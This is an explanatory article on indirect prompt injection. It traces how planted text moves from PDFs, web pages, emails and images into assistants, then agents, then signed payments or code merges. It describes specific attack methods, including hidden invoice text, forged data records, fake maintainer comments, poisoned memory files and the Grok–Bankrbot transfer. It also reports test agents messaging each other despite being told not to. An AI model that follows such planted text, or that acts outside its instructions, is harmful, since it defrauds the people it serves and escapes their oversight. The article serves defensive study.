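# How prompt injection travels from a document through an assistant to an agent and into signed output

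## What is prompt injection, and which layers can it cross?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model acts on it as though its developer or user had written it. A few sentences in a web page, email or PDF can be enough, without a password or a flaw in the program's code. The harm depends on where the model's output goes next. A misleading answer may do little damage on a screen, but it can do much more if another program sends a message, moves money or publishes software because of it.

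Prompt injection exploits the way a language model takes in text. A developer writes standing instructions for the application, the user adds a request, and the application adds the material the request concerns. All of this goes into the context window, the text from which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no internal distinction between "instructions" and "data". Developers can tag the added material as data and train a model to rank its instructions above anything in that material. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but he sees them as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one.

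The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits it to the software developer Simon Willison, who modelled it on SQL injection. In that older attack, someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and pass the user's values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. The same defence isn't available for a language model, because it has no separate place to put the values.

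In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who might type a message that makes a chatbot reveal its developer's confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't use the system but plants instructions in content that a model will later read on behalf of a user, who becomes the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

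The second term comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed a malicious user, but search engines and office programs were starting to feed web pages, emails and files to language models, so anyone who could write such a page or email could now reach the model. They tried the attack on Bing's chatbot, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. In Microsoft's Edge browser, a sidebar let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, and text on the page that the user could not see still changed the chatbot's behaviour. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on products in public use, but they did not measure how often it would succeed. As Brodt and colleagues observe, one poisoned page or file can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

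### Assistants, agents, credentials and signatures

An assistant is a language-model system that reads material and summarises it or answers questions about it for a user. It has few or no powers to act. An agent is a language-model system that acts through tools and can send, pay, publish or run code. Six agencies from five countries make much the same distinction in their joint guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agents as systems that use language models to reason, plan, decide and act on their own. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), contrasts them with generative AI, which makes text, images or sound for people to use. The agencies add that agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying model, and give the example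 of an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware because a phishing email contained an instruction to do so. A summariser that gains the power to send replies has become an agent, at least for replies, even if the product keeps its name.

The model in an agent still only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, and the result comes back into the context window as more text. According to Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, this text typically has no explicit mark of how far to trust it.

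A caller that sends a tool call to a service must present a credential, such as a token, a key or a logged-in session, that proves its identity and determines what it may do. A payment system, for instance, might let one program read balances and another submit transfers.

To create a digital signature, the signer's software combines the content with a secret key to produce a short value, which anyone with the matching public key can check against the content. If a single character has changed, the check fails. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists three services that a proper signature provides: it authenticates the data's origin, protects its integrity, and supports non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. The list does not include confirming that the content is true or that anyone at the signing organisation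 wanted it. A signed artefact is any output with a digital signature, such as a software package, an email or a payment order. The receiver is the person, program or organisation that gets the artefact and decides whether to rely on it.

### An invoice with hidden text

Suppose a manufacturer receives a PDF invoice for €18,400 from its regular parts supplier. An attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and altered the file before it went out. Everything visible on the page is correct, including the supplier's bank account. But the PDF also contains hidden text instructing any model that summarises the invoice to report an account the attacker controls instead.

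An accounts clerk at the manufacturer asks an assistant, which cannot make payments, for a summary. The summary gives the supplier, the amount, the due date and the attacker's account number. The clerk confirms that the amount matches the purchase order and puts the summary in the queue of a payments agent. The agent, which holds a credential for the manufacturer's payment system, fills in a payment order from the summary and submits it. The system signs the order with the manufacturer's key, and the bank verifies the signature and sends the money. The clerk could have caught the change by comparing the account number in the summary with the one on the page, but people ask for summaries largely so they don't have to go back to the page.

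The opening of this story closely resembles a reported attack. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake priority action, a change to the vendor's payment details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported the finding. It comes from a company that sells security products, and the magazine's account does not establish that anyone paid. The attack also relied on an employee to make the transfer, whereas in the fictional case an agent has that role.

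The attacker in the example does not need to jailbreak any model, which would mean making it do something it would normally refuse, because paying invoices is the agent's job. Brodt and colleagues make the general point that injection alone may be enough when the planted instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. Some experimental evidence suggests that invoices suit this purpose well. In one task from the tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), human attackers presented a harmful request as part of an ordinary bill. They succeeded against all four targeted models when the models read the bill as text, and against three when the models read it as an image. One task is weak evidence for a general claim about invoices, but it shows that the disguise can work without elaborate trickery.

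### Four crossings and their checks

The attacker's choice of account number travels from the document to the assistant, then to the agent, the signed artefact and finally the receiver. Most of these crossings have a check, and in the example every check gives the correct result. The email came from the supplier's mailbox, the summary came from the manufacturer's assistant, the credential belongs to the payments agent, and the signature is the manufacturer's. No check covers who chose the account number. The attack still has to get through all four crossings, so it fails if the assistant ignores the hidden text.

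Between the document and the assistant, a mail filter usually checks the sending domain's reputation and scans the attachment for malware. A message that carries an injection can pass both checks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one email in Barracuda's research came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past reputation-based filters. These checks do not ordinarily compare the text that software extracts from a file with the text that a person sees. To build the benchmark *CrackedPDFs* (2026), researchers added text to harmless PDFs so that software would extract it while the page still looked benign. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes an innocuous example, an algebra quiz with five ordinary questions, an optional challenge and a further problem that did not appear on the page. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex,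 produced correct worked answers and also solved the invisible problem, although both had noticed something odd about the document.

A handoff is any route by which one system's output becomes another's input, such as a message, a summary, a shared file, a memory entry or a public post. When an assistant hands off to an agent, the receiving software may check that the message came through a recognised channel, but it often checks little else. Chu describes agents as trusting messages from other agents because of the sender's role or rank, and as treating tool outputs as facts about the world. This describes common designs, based on a survey of 116 papers, and a particular product may well do better. Where it holds, the handoff loses information about which statements came from outside, which the assistant's software still had. In the summary of the invoice, an account number that an attacker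 supplied appears next to an amount that the clerk has confirmed, and the wording doesn't distinguish them. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model could pass on summaries whose content an attacker had chosen, and that its confident tone would encourage users to rely on them.

The payment system then checks the agent's credential and whether that credential allows supplier payments. Both checks pass. Nobody has stolen the credential, and the agent is using it for the kind of task the agent was built for. The system does not check whose purpose the payment serves, which makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks it. The signing step usually adds no check of its own. If the payment system accepts the order, it signs the order, and the signature now covers the attacker's account number.

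At the last crossing, the bank can use the manufacturer's public key to verify that the order was signed with the manufacturer's private key and hasn't been altered since. These checks protect against forgery and tampering in transit, but here the alteration came before the signature. The bank never sees the PDF or the summary, so it can't compare them with the order. A company that installs a signed software package is in a similar position. According to Chu, one standing assumption of agent systems is that installed tools and packages are benign. A valid signature is one common reason for that trust.

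Brodt and colleagues instead divide these attacks into a "promptware kill chain" of seven stages: initial access (the injection itself), privilege escalation (jailbreaking), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. An attack may skip or merge some stages. The stages describe what the attacker has achieved, while the four crossings describe where the attacker's content has reached and which check it meets there. In their scheme, the handoff from assistant to agent falls under lateral movement, but there is no separate stage for a receiver's reliance on signed output. The closest they come is noting, under phishing, that people who get messages from a hijacked email assistant cannot tell them from legitimate ones.

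## How does text in a document become an instruction to an assistant?

In the invoice example, the clerk sees the page as a PDF viewer draws it, while the assistant gets text that a program has extracted from the file and placed in the context window beside the clerk's request. Text that is hidden from the clerk can therefore still reach the assistant.

### From file to context window

A PDF stores its characters along with their font, size, colour and position. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but a text extractor mainly uses the characters, so type that is white on a white background, too small to read or beyond the edge of the page can come out looking like every other line. Text can also sit in parts of a file that viewers and browsers don't normally show, such as the title and keywords in a PDF's metadata or the comments in a web page's source code. Search Engine World's *Google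 Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* lists comments, hidden text, user reviews and feeds among the places where instructions for AI agents can sit. If the text is inside an image, the software either runs character recognition or passes the image to a model that accepts images, and both methods may pick up lettering too faint for a person to notice.

How much of this reaches the model depends on the software between the document and the model, and some of that software filters well. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the page-reading tools of agents that operate a web browser. Such a tool fetches the page's code, strips the formatting tags, removes invisible content and gives each remaining button, link and passage an identifier, often a number. The model receives the resulting list. The agent's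 software keeps a private table that links each identifier to the real element, so when the model outputs a command to click item 7, the software clicks the matching element.

Removing invisible content eliminates some places to hide instructions, but Choi and colleagues still attacked these agents with visible text in an ordinary product review. Hiding the text only keeps human readers from noticing it, and they may never look at the reviews.

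The extracted material usually enters the context window in a structured format. An email, for example, becomes a record with labelled fields for the sender, subject and body. The email service fills in the sender, while whoever wrote the message controls the subject and body. A conventional program can keep these fields apart by strict rules, but the model receives them in the same stream of text as everything else, separated only by field names and punctuation.

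Whether a sentence in that stream works as an instruction depends on what the model writes next. The model might report to the clerk that the invoice contains a strange request about bank details, or it might give the new account number without comment. Developers train their models to point out the request, and much of the published testing measures how often the models fail to do so.

### Commands and forged data

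The hidden text in the invoice is a command. Choi and colleagues call this instruction injection. They distinguish it from agent data injection, in which the planted text imitates trusted information, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of an earlier tool call, and contains no command.

Their definition treats the model as a function of three inputs: the instructions *I*, the trusted data *T* that the agent or its tools generated, and the untrusted data *U* that outsiders can write. In both attacks the attacker can only add text, *A*, to the untrusted data. Instruction injection succeeds when

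LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

which means that the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*),

so that the output is almost the same as if one of the agent's own tools had supplied the attacker's text. The user's task stays the same, and the agent carries it out using false information.

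In the invoice example, an attacker could replace the command with a forged result from a lookup in the manufacturer's supplier register, showing that the new account matches the one on file. A simpler version would add a second set of bank details. Choi and colleagues note a similar attack by Zhang and colleagues, who hid invented work experience in résumés to influence screening software. Choi and colleagues class it separately because the model treats the false experience as part of the résumé, not as something more trustworthy.

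The forgery works because a language model interprets structure loosely. In SQL injection, the attacker has to reproduce the exact punctuation that ends a value in the database. Choi and colleagues found that a model will often accept an approximation. If the body of an email imitates the start of another email record, the mail program still processes it as one email, but the model may process it as two, the second apparently from a colleague. The imitation can work even with punctuation that a conventional program would reject.

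They tried three forgeries on products in public use. The first targeted browser agents. The attacker wrote a product review containing a fake entry for a button to show more reviews, and gave it the number of the page's real "buy now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model requested a click on that number and the agent made a purchase. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which number the elements of a page in order, so an attacker can predict the number. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which assigns random identifiers.

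The other two forgeries worked on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub. An outsider has posted a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from a maintainer, and the agent runs the command recommended in that text. In the other, the developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is sound. The description of the change contains a fake record of the agent fetching the code, and the code in that record is harmless. The agent reviews the harmless code and merges the malicious code. By default, the agents ask for the user's approval before acting, but the explanation they show is based on the model's mistaken reading. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

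Choi and colleagues measured this weakness by asking six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, simple questions about structured records, such as who wrote the first comment. When the records were in JSON, a common data format, the models returned the attacker's false value in 31.3% to 43.3% of the attacks. For lists of web page elements, the range was 33.3% to 100%. The success rate dropped to between 11.8% and 20.0% when the researchers planted stray fields instead of a complete JSON record.

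Choi and colleagues then tested whole agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and office software. With no added defence, an agent built on GPT-5.2 was misled by 0.2% of 935 planted commands and 49.1% of 108 data forgeries. The test used simulated accounts and a single model that newer ones have since replaced, and it assumed that the attacker knew the format of the agent's data. Choi and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because an attacker can inspect open-source tools or run the product on their own machine. Still, the gap between the two rates is too large for details of the set-up to explain.

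A filter that looks for commands misses a forged record because the record contains none. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens text before the model reads it, flagged 326 of the 935 commands and none of the 108 forgeries. With the filter in place, the forgeries succeeded 50.0% of the time, about as often as without it. Another product, AlignmentCheck, uses a model to judge whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 forgeries, since merging a change that has passed review is what the developer asked for. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of them.

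A cruder filter can remove any punctuation that might pass for structure. This cut the forgeries' success rate on JSON records to 3.0% or less, but it also damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths, and the models' accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. Adding random tags to field names did much less damage and worked about as well on the simple questions, but 28.7% of the forgeries still succeeded in the agent test. Most of those added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total. Only a much stricter design, which tracks the origin of every value, stopped all 108 forgeries.

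### How often models follow planted instructions

GPT-5.2's 0.2% on planted commands was measured with an existing set of commands that nobody had adapted to the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, attack success rates (the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is reached) were as high as 92% for models from the same period, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. An attack success rate means little unless we know the number of attempts and whether the attacks were adaptive, that is, designed with knowledge of the defence.

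In the same test, attackers succeeded far more often when they could make repeated attempts. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5, the best performer, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed over 99% of the time. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but keep failing in others however often the attacker tries.

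By July 2026, attack success rates against the best models had fallen a long way. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* identifies the benchmark as Gray Swan's and adds that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

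Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant than Opus 5. If the comparison includes the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers should succeed against Opus 5.5 within 15 attempts at most about 2% of the time.

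The evidence on OpenAI's models is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection, but the figures here are second-hand. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT consultancy, gives a failure rate against indirect injections of 8.5% for Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. The 4.8% matches neither of Opus 5's Gray Swan results, so both figures probably come from another test. They are given only as shares of scenarios, without the number of attempts the attacker had or whether the attacks were adaptive. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which is a failure rate of 2.87% for indirect injections. The number of attempts and whether the attacks were adaptive are unclear here too.

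Independent figures for several developers became available in late 2026, when Gray Swan launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. At the other end, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, was compromised 94.3% of the time. A company's exposure depends heavily on which model its assistant uses. The tracker's figures probably aren't comparable with those from July, because Opus 5's 2.0% would have put it ahead of both Gemini models.

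Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that its attacks come from public contests, and the company runs each new model on its benchmarks. In October 2026 it relaunched its contest for the era of agents, with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants can adapt their attacks to the models in the contest, but a model released later seems to face attacks that people developed against other models. Its score may therefore understate what someone could achieve by targeting it specifically.

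Anthropic has also tested its models against adaptive attackers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's frontier models against such attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks that involved operating a graphical screen. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had the same weakness. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack it failed in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

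Security vendors sometimes report higher attack success rates. PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of business tasks, has the highest rates on frontier models from every provider. It also says the benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5%.

The attacker in the invoice example gets one attempt with each altered file, but could also alter next month's invoice or send similar files to a thousand companies. At 0.2% per attempt, a thousand files would produce about two false summaries, if the benchmark rate carries over to real invoices. The published rates for the newest models concern planted instructions, so they don't show whether those models have become better at spotting forged data.

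### Planted text on the public web

In a post on 23 April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers looked for known injection patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. They found pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to influence search rankings, text meant to keep agents away, and attempts to steal data.

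Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as attributing most of the prompt injections it found on web pages to individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks, without the advanced techniques in published research. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought this simple injection was unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the number of pages could still be small.

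The search could also miss injections because of where it looked. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media, and a crawl of public websites would not find an injection in a private email or a supplier's invoice. Like a command filter, a search for known patterns may not catch a forged author name or a fake tool result, and it is most likely to miss the most careful attackers.

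Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own real-world evidence in the same week. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of web pages, followed on 29 April. Finding an instruction on a page shows that somebody put it there, but the instruction can do harm only if an agent visits the page, the text survives extraction, the model follows it, and the agent's tools permit the action.

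Security researchers have shown that the whole sequence can work in a commercial product. Cross cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. That demonstration doesn't show that anyone used the vulnerability to steal data. The unauthorised release of Cline, a coding tool, is firmer evidence of consequences. In that case, the injection was in the title of a GitHub issue.

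## How does the instruction pass from the assistant to an agent?

The hidden text in the invoice doesn't mention the payments agent, and the attacker may not know the manufacturer has one. Suppose the assistant's summary ends with the line "Pay €18,400 to the account ending 4471 by 30 November." When the clerk puts the summary in the agent's queue, the queue records the clerk as the person who submitted it. The agent now has a routine request from an authorised employee about a real debt to a real supplier.

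The command to the assistant stays in the PDF. Only its result, the false account number, reaches the agent, where a filter for planted commands would miss it. The agent could still catch the change by comparing the number with the one used for earlier payments to the supplier, but the summary gives it no reason to.

### What a handoff leaves out

The assistant's software has a record of where the invoice came from, but it usually passes only the model's text to the agent. It could also send the record as a label kept outside the model, but many systems don't.

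In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for one component accepting another's output without an independent check. Schwarz's taxonomy of 41 weaknesses includes cases where a model decodes or infers an instruction and later stages treat it as authorised. The tests ran in August and September 2025 on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in text-only sessions without tools, so they are stronger evidence of how models interpret text than of what an agent would do with it.

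When one agent delegates part of a job to a second, the second agent receives the request as coming from another agent, often with the privileges of the user who started the conversation. AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, found that an attacker could exploit this in Now Assist, the AI system of the workplace platform ServiceNow (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, gave an administrator account access to two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. Costello then used a low-level account, which could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, to file a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it brought in the second, which copied the contents of a confidential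 ticket into the ticket Costello had filed. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user administrator rights.

ServiceNow's database recorded who owned the malicious ticket, but the agents' privileges depended on who had started the conversation. The two agents could discover each other without anyone linking them in a workflow, because ServiceNow by default grouped agents on the same channel into a team and made them discoverable to one another. The company told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

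### Shared memory and files

When an agent relies on memory, an injection can cause harm days or weeks later. In the invoice example, the assistant might save a note that the supplier has changed banks. An agent that consulted the note the next month would pay the attacker even if the new invoice contained no injection, and an investigator who examined only that invoice would find no sign of the attack.

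In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind on OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. OpenClaw keeps memories, rules of conduct and small programs in files that it loads at the start of every session. The researchers connected it to working Gmail and Stripe accounts and devised 12 harmful scenarios, such as an unauthorised refund. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they verified the result outside the agent, for example by checking that Stripe had issued the refund.

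The attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average across four models when the files were clean. The average rose to 74.4% when the researchers had planted false memories, usually in an earlier session, to 68.3% with planted programs, and to 64.3% with altered rules. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant of the four, but false memories still raised the success rate against it from 10.0% to 44.2%. A false memory can make a harmful request look like established practice, so the model is less likely to stop for confirmation.

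The models stored between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories. Wang, Tu and colleagues then told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or rules. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less depending on the model. The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, a channel that owners use to talk to OpenClaw. The experiment therefore shows what a false memory can do once it is stored, but not how often a stranger's document would get one stored.

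Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied what happens after a false entry reaches shared memory. In their pipeline, four components share one working record. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator reviews the Researcher's findings, and an Executor carries out whatever the Validator approves. For the memory attack, they replaced the Validator with a routine that wrote a forged approval into the record, and the Executor then carried out every unsafe task.

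The 100% figure follows from the set-up, because the forged approval replaced the model's review. The result was more informative when the researchers added a check at the Executor that compared each action with a separate policy. No unsafe task got through, even though the Validator was still compromised. They also tested requiring a cryptographic signature on each approval, which on its own made no difference against an attacker who held the signing key.

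### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

An assistant can pass an instruction to an agent through a public post if the agent watches social media for commands, as Bankrbot does. People tag Bankrbot in posts on the social network X to create or send crypto tokens, and Bankr, the platform behind it, automatically sets up a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, has one of these wallets. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot announced that it had sent three billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an address that turned out to be an attacker's.

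The fullest account is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which reconstructs the events from posts on X and the public transaction record. The attacker's post reportedly contained a payment instruction in Morse code, but it had disappeared by then, so its exact wording is unknown. Grok translated the code into plain English in a public reply that also tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet, and Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer.

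Grok had translated some Morse code, which is a reasonable thing to ask of an assistant. X correctly showed Grok's account as the author of the reply, and under Bankr's rules whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. The attacker had chosen the words of the reply without stealing a key or gaining control of the account or wallet, and Bankrbot could not tell from the reply that someone else had chosen them.

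The wallet could send so much because it held a Bankr Club Membership, a collectible token (an NFT) that expands what a wallet may do on the platform. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave Grok's wallet the membership, and this activated the wallet's full transfer powers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) also reports that the attacker sent the NFT first. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker identified the membership in the wallet beforehand, which neither confirms nor rules out a gift. If the other two accounts are right, a stranger could expand a wallet's permissions by sending it the NFT.

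Bankrbot had also lost a safeguard against instructions from Grok. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that DRB began when a user asked Grok to name a new token and Grok suggested DebtReliefBot. After 17 tokens had appeared, the developers stopped Bankrbot from responding to Grok. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, later said that an earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies so that one model couldn't inject instructions into another. This was probably the same block, although the two explanations for it differ. A rewrite of the software omitted the block, so Bankrbot began to obey Grok again.

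Estimates of the loss vary with the price of DRB. BeInCrypto puts it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated text, at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker quickly sold the tokens. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. A group called the DRB Task Force objected that the attacker had offered the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. An article on the crypto exchange MEXC's website claims that Grok's wallet recovered all the funds. The 80% figure is better supported, because it comes from 0xDeployer, who is Bankr's developer, and two outlets describe the remaining 20% as unsettled.

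Newer models may be less likely to repeat the mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline simulations, including the Grok transfer. The small, older model Llama-3.1-8B made the transfer. Five current models, among them two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not. But there were few runs, so for incidents that none of the five repeated, the results show only that the true rate is probably below 11% to 20%. The researchers also lacked Bankr's logs. A better model might question an odd payment, but it still couldn't tell who had chosen the words in Grok's reply.

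Real harm from prompt injection also seems rare so far, at least in public reports. Of the 72 incidents of real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues judged suitable for replication, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Victims may not notice or report a successful injection, so two could be an undercount. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injections, so anyone who judged the danger from demonstrations alone would expect far more thefts than have been recorded.

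Bankr's developers knew that Grok's replies could reach their bot, and had once blocked them. Agents can also start using a channel that nobody assigned to them. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that one of them had opened. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which lacked a key they needed. A line in a configuration file listed a message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When the line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents messaged each other even though the researchers had told them not to.

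These runs contained no injected instruction, and no agent shared a key, because the agents that held the keys never opened the board. An attacker's text could travel through the same kind of channel if the right agent happened to read it. A company that lists its handoffs from a design document could therefore miss some.

### Instructions decoded from images

Grok translated Morse code into a readable instruction. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that hides an instruction in the pixels or metadata of the company logo in an email signature. Neither the recipient nor an ordinary mail filter would see it there. In the paper's simulated office system, one agent used a tool to extract the hidden text, then passed it to the other agents as ordinary output. The coordinating agent then called a tool that exported passwords and other secrets.

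All 24 attacks succeeded when the system had no defence. Two scanners that searched the decoded text for suspicious wording each missed 15. Many systems that track origin mark text as untrusted when it arrives from a web page or an email, but in these attacks there is no text to mark until the tool decodes the image. Yocam and colleagues' software therefore attaches the mark as the tool decodes it. They acknowledge that the mark can still be lost if an agent paraphrases the instruction and passes it on through a channel the software doesn't monitor.

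The attack depends on a tool that extracts hidden data, so a summariser that treats the logo as a picture would never recover the instruction. The test agents also ran on a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The 24 successes show that nothing in the undefended system stopped the attack, but they don't predict how a leading model would respond. Earlier studies that Yocam and colleagues cite found that attackers who gave such images directly to commercial models succeeded 24% to 32% of the time.

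### How often attacks spread between agents

According to Paul and Nandy's *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) was the first demonstration of malicious prompts that copy themselves from one agent to the next, like a computer virus. The invoice attack doesn't need to copy itself, because a single false number only has to survive one handoff. Paul and Nandy measured a wider range of attacks on a six-agent system that analyses company filings. An orchestrator divides up the work and combines the results, and the other five agents retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output.

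They tested 14 routes with 50 attack texts each. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role, despite instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Where the attack enters | Routes and success rates | Category rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Overriding the instructions 22%; imitating a system message 18%; redefining the task 16% | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%; replies from outside services 44%; tool descriptions 42%; changed data formats 38% | 43% |
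| Messages between agents | Poisoned replies 36%; imitating a system message 34%; requests outside the normal chain 26%; long replies that crowd out instructions 28% | 31% |
| Orchestrator | Misrouted tasks 32%; corrupted combination of results 28%; tasks prevented from ending 24% | 28% |

The routes between agents begin with an agent that the attacker has already compromised, so the 31% in the table describes only the next step. It therefore doesn't show that a handoff is harder to attack than a document, even though the rate for documents is higher, at 43%. How such rates combine along a chain depends on whether the same attack text can pass every step. Attacks through the orchestrator have the lowest rate of the three indirect categories, but Paul and Nandy consider them the most damaging when they succeed, because the orchestrator directs all the other agents.

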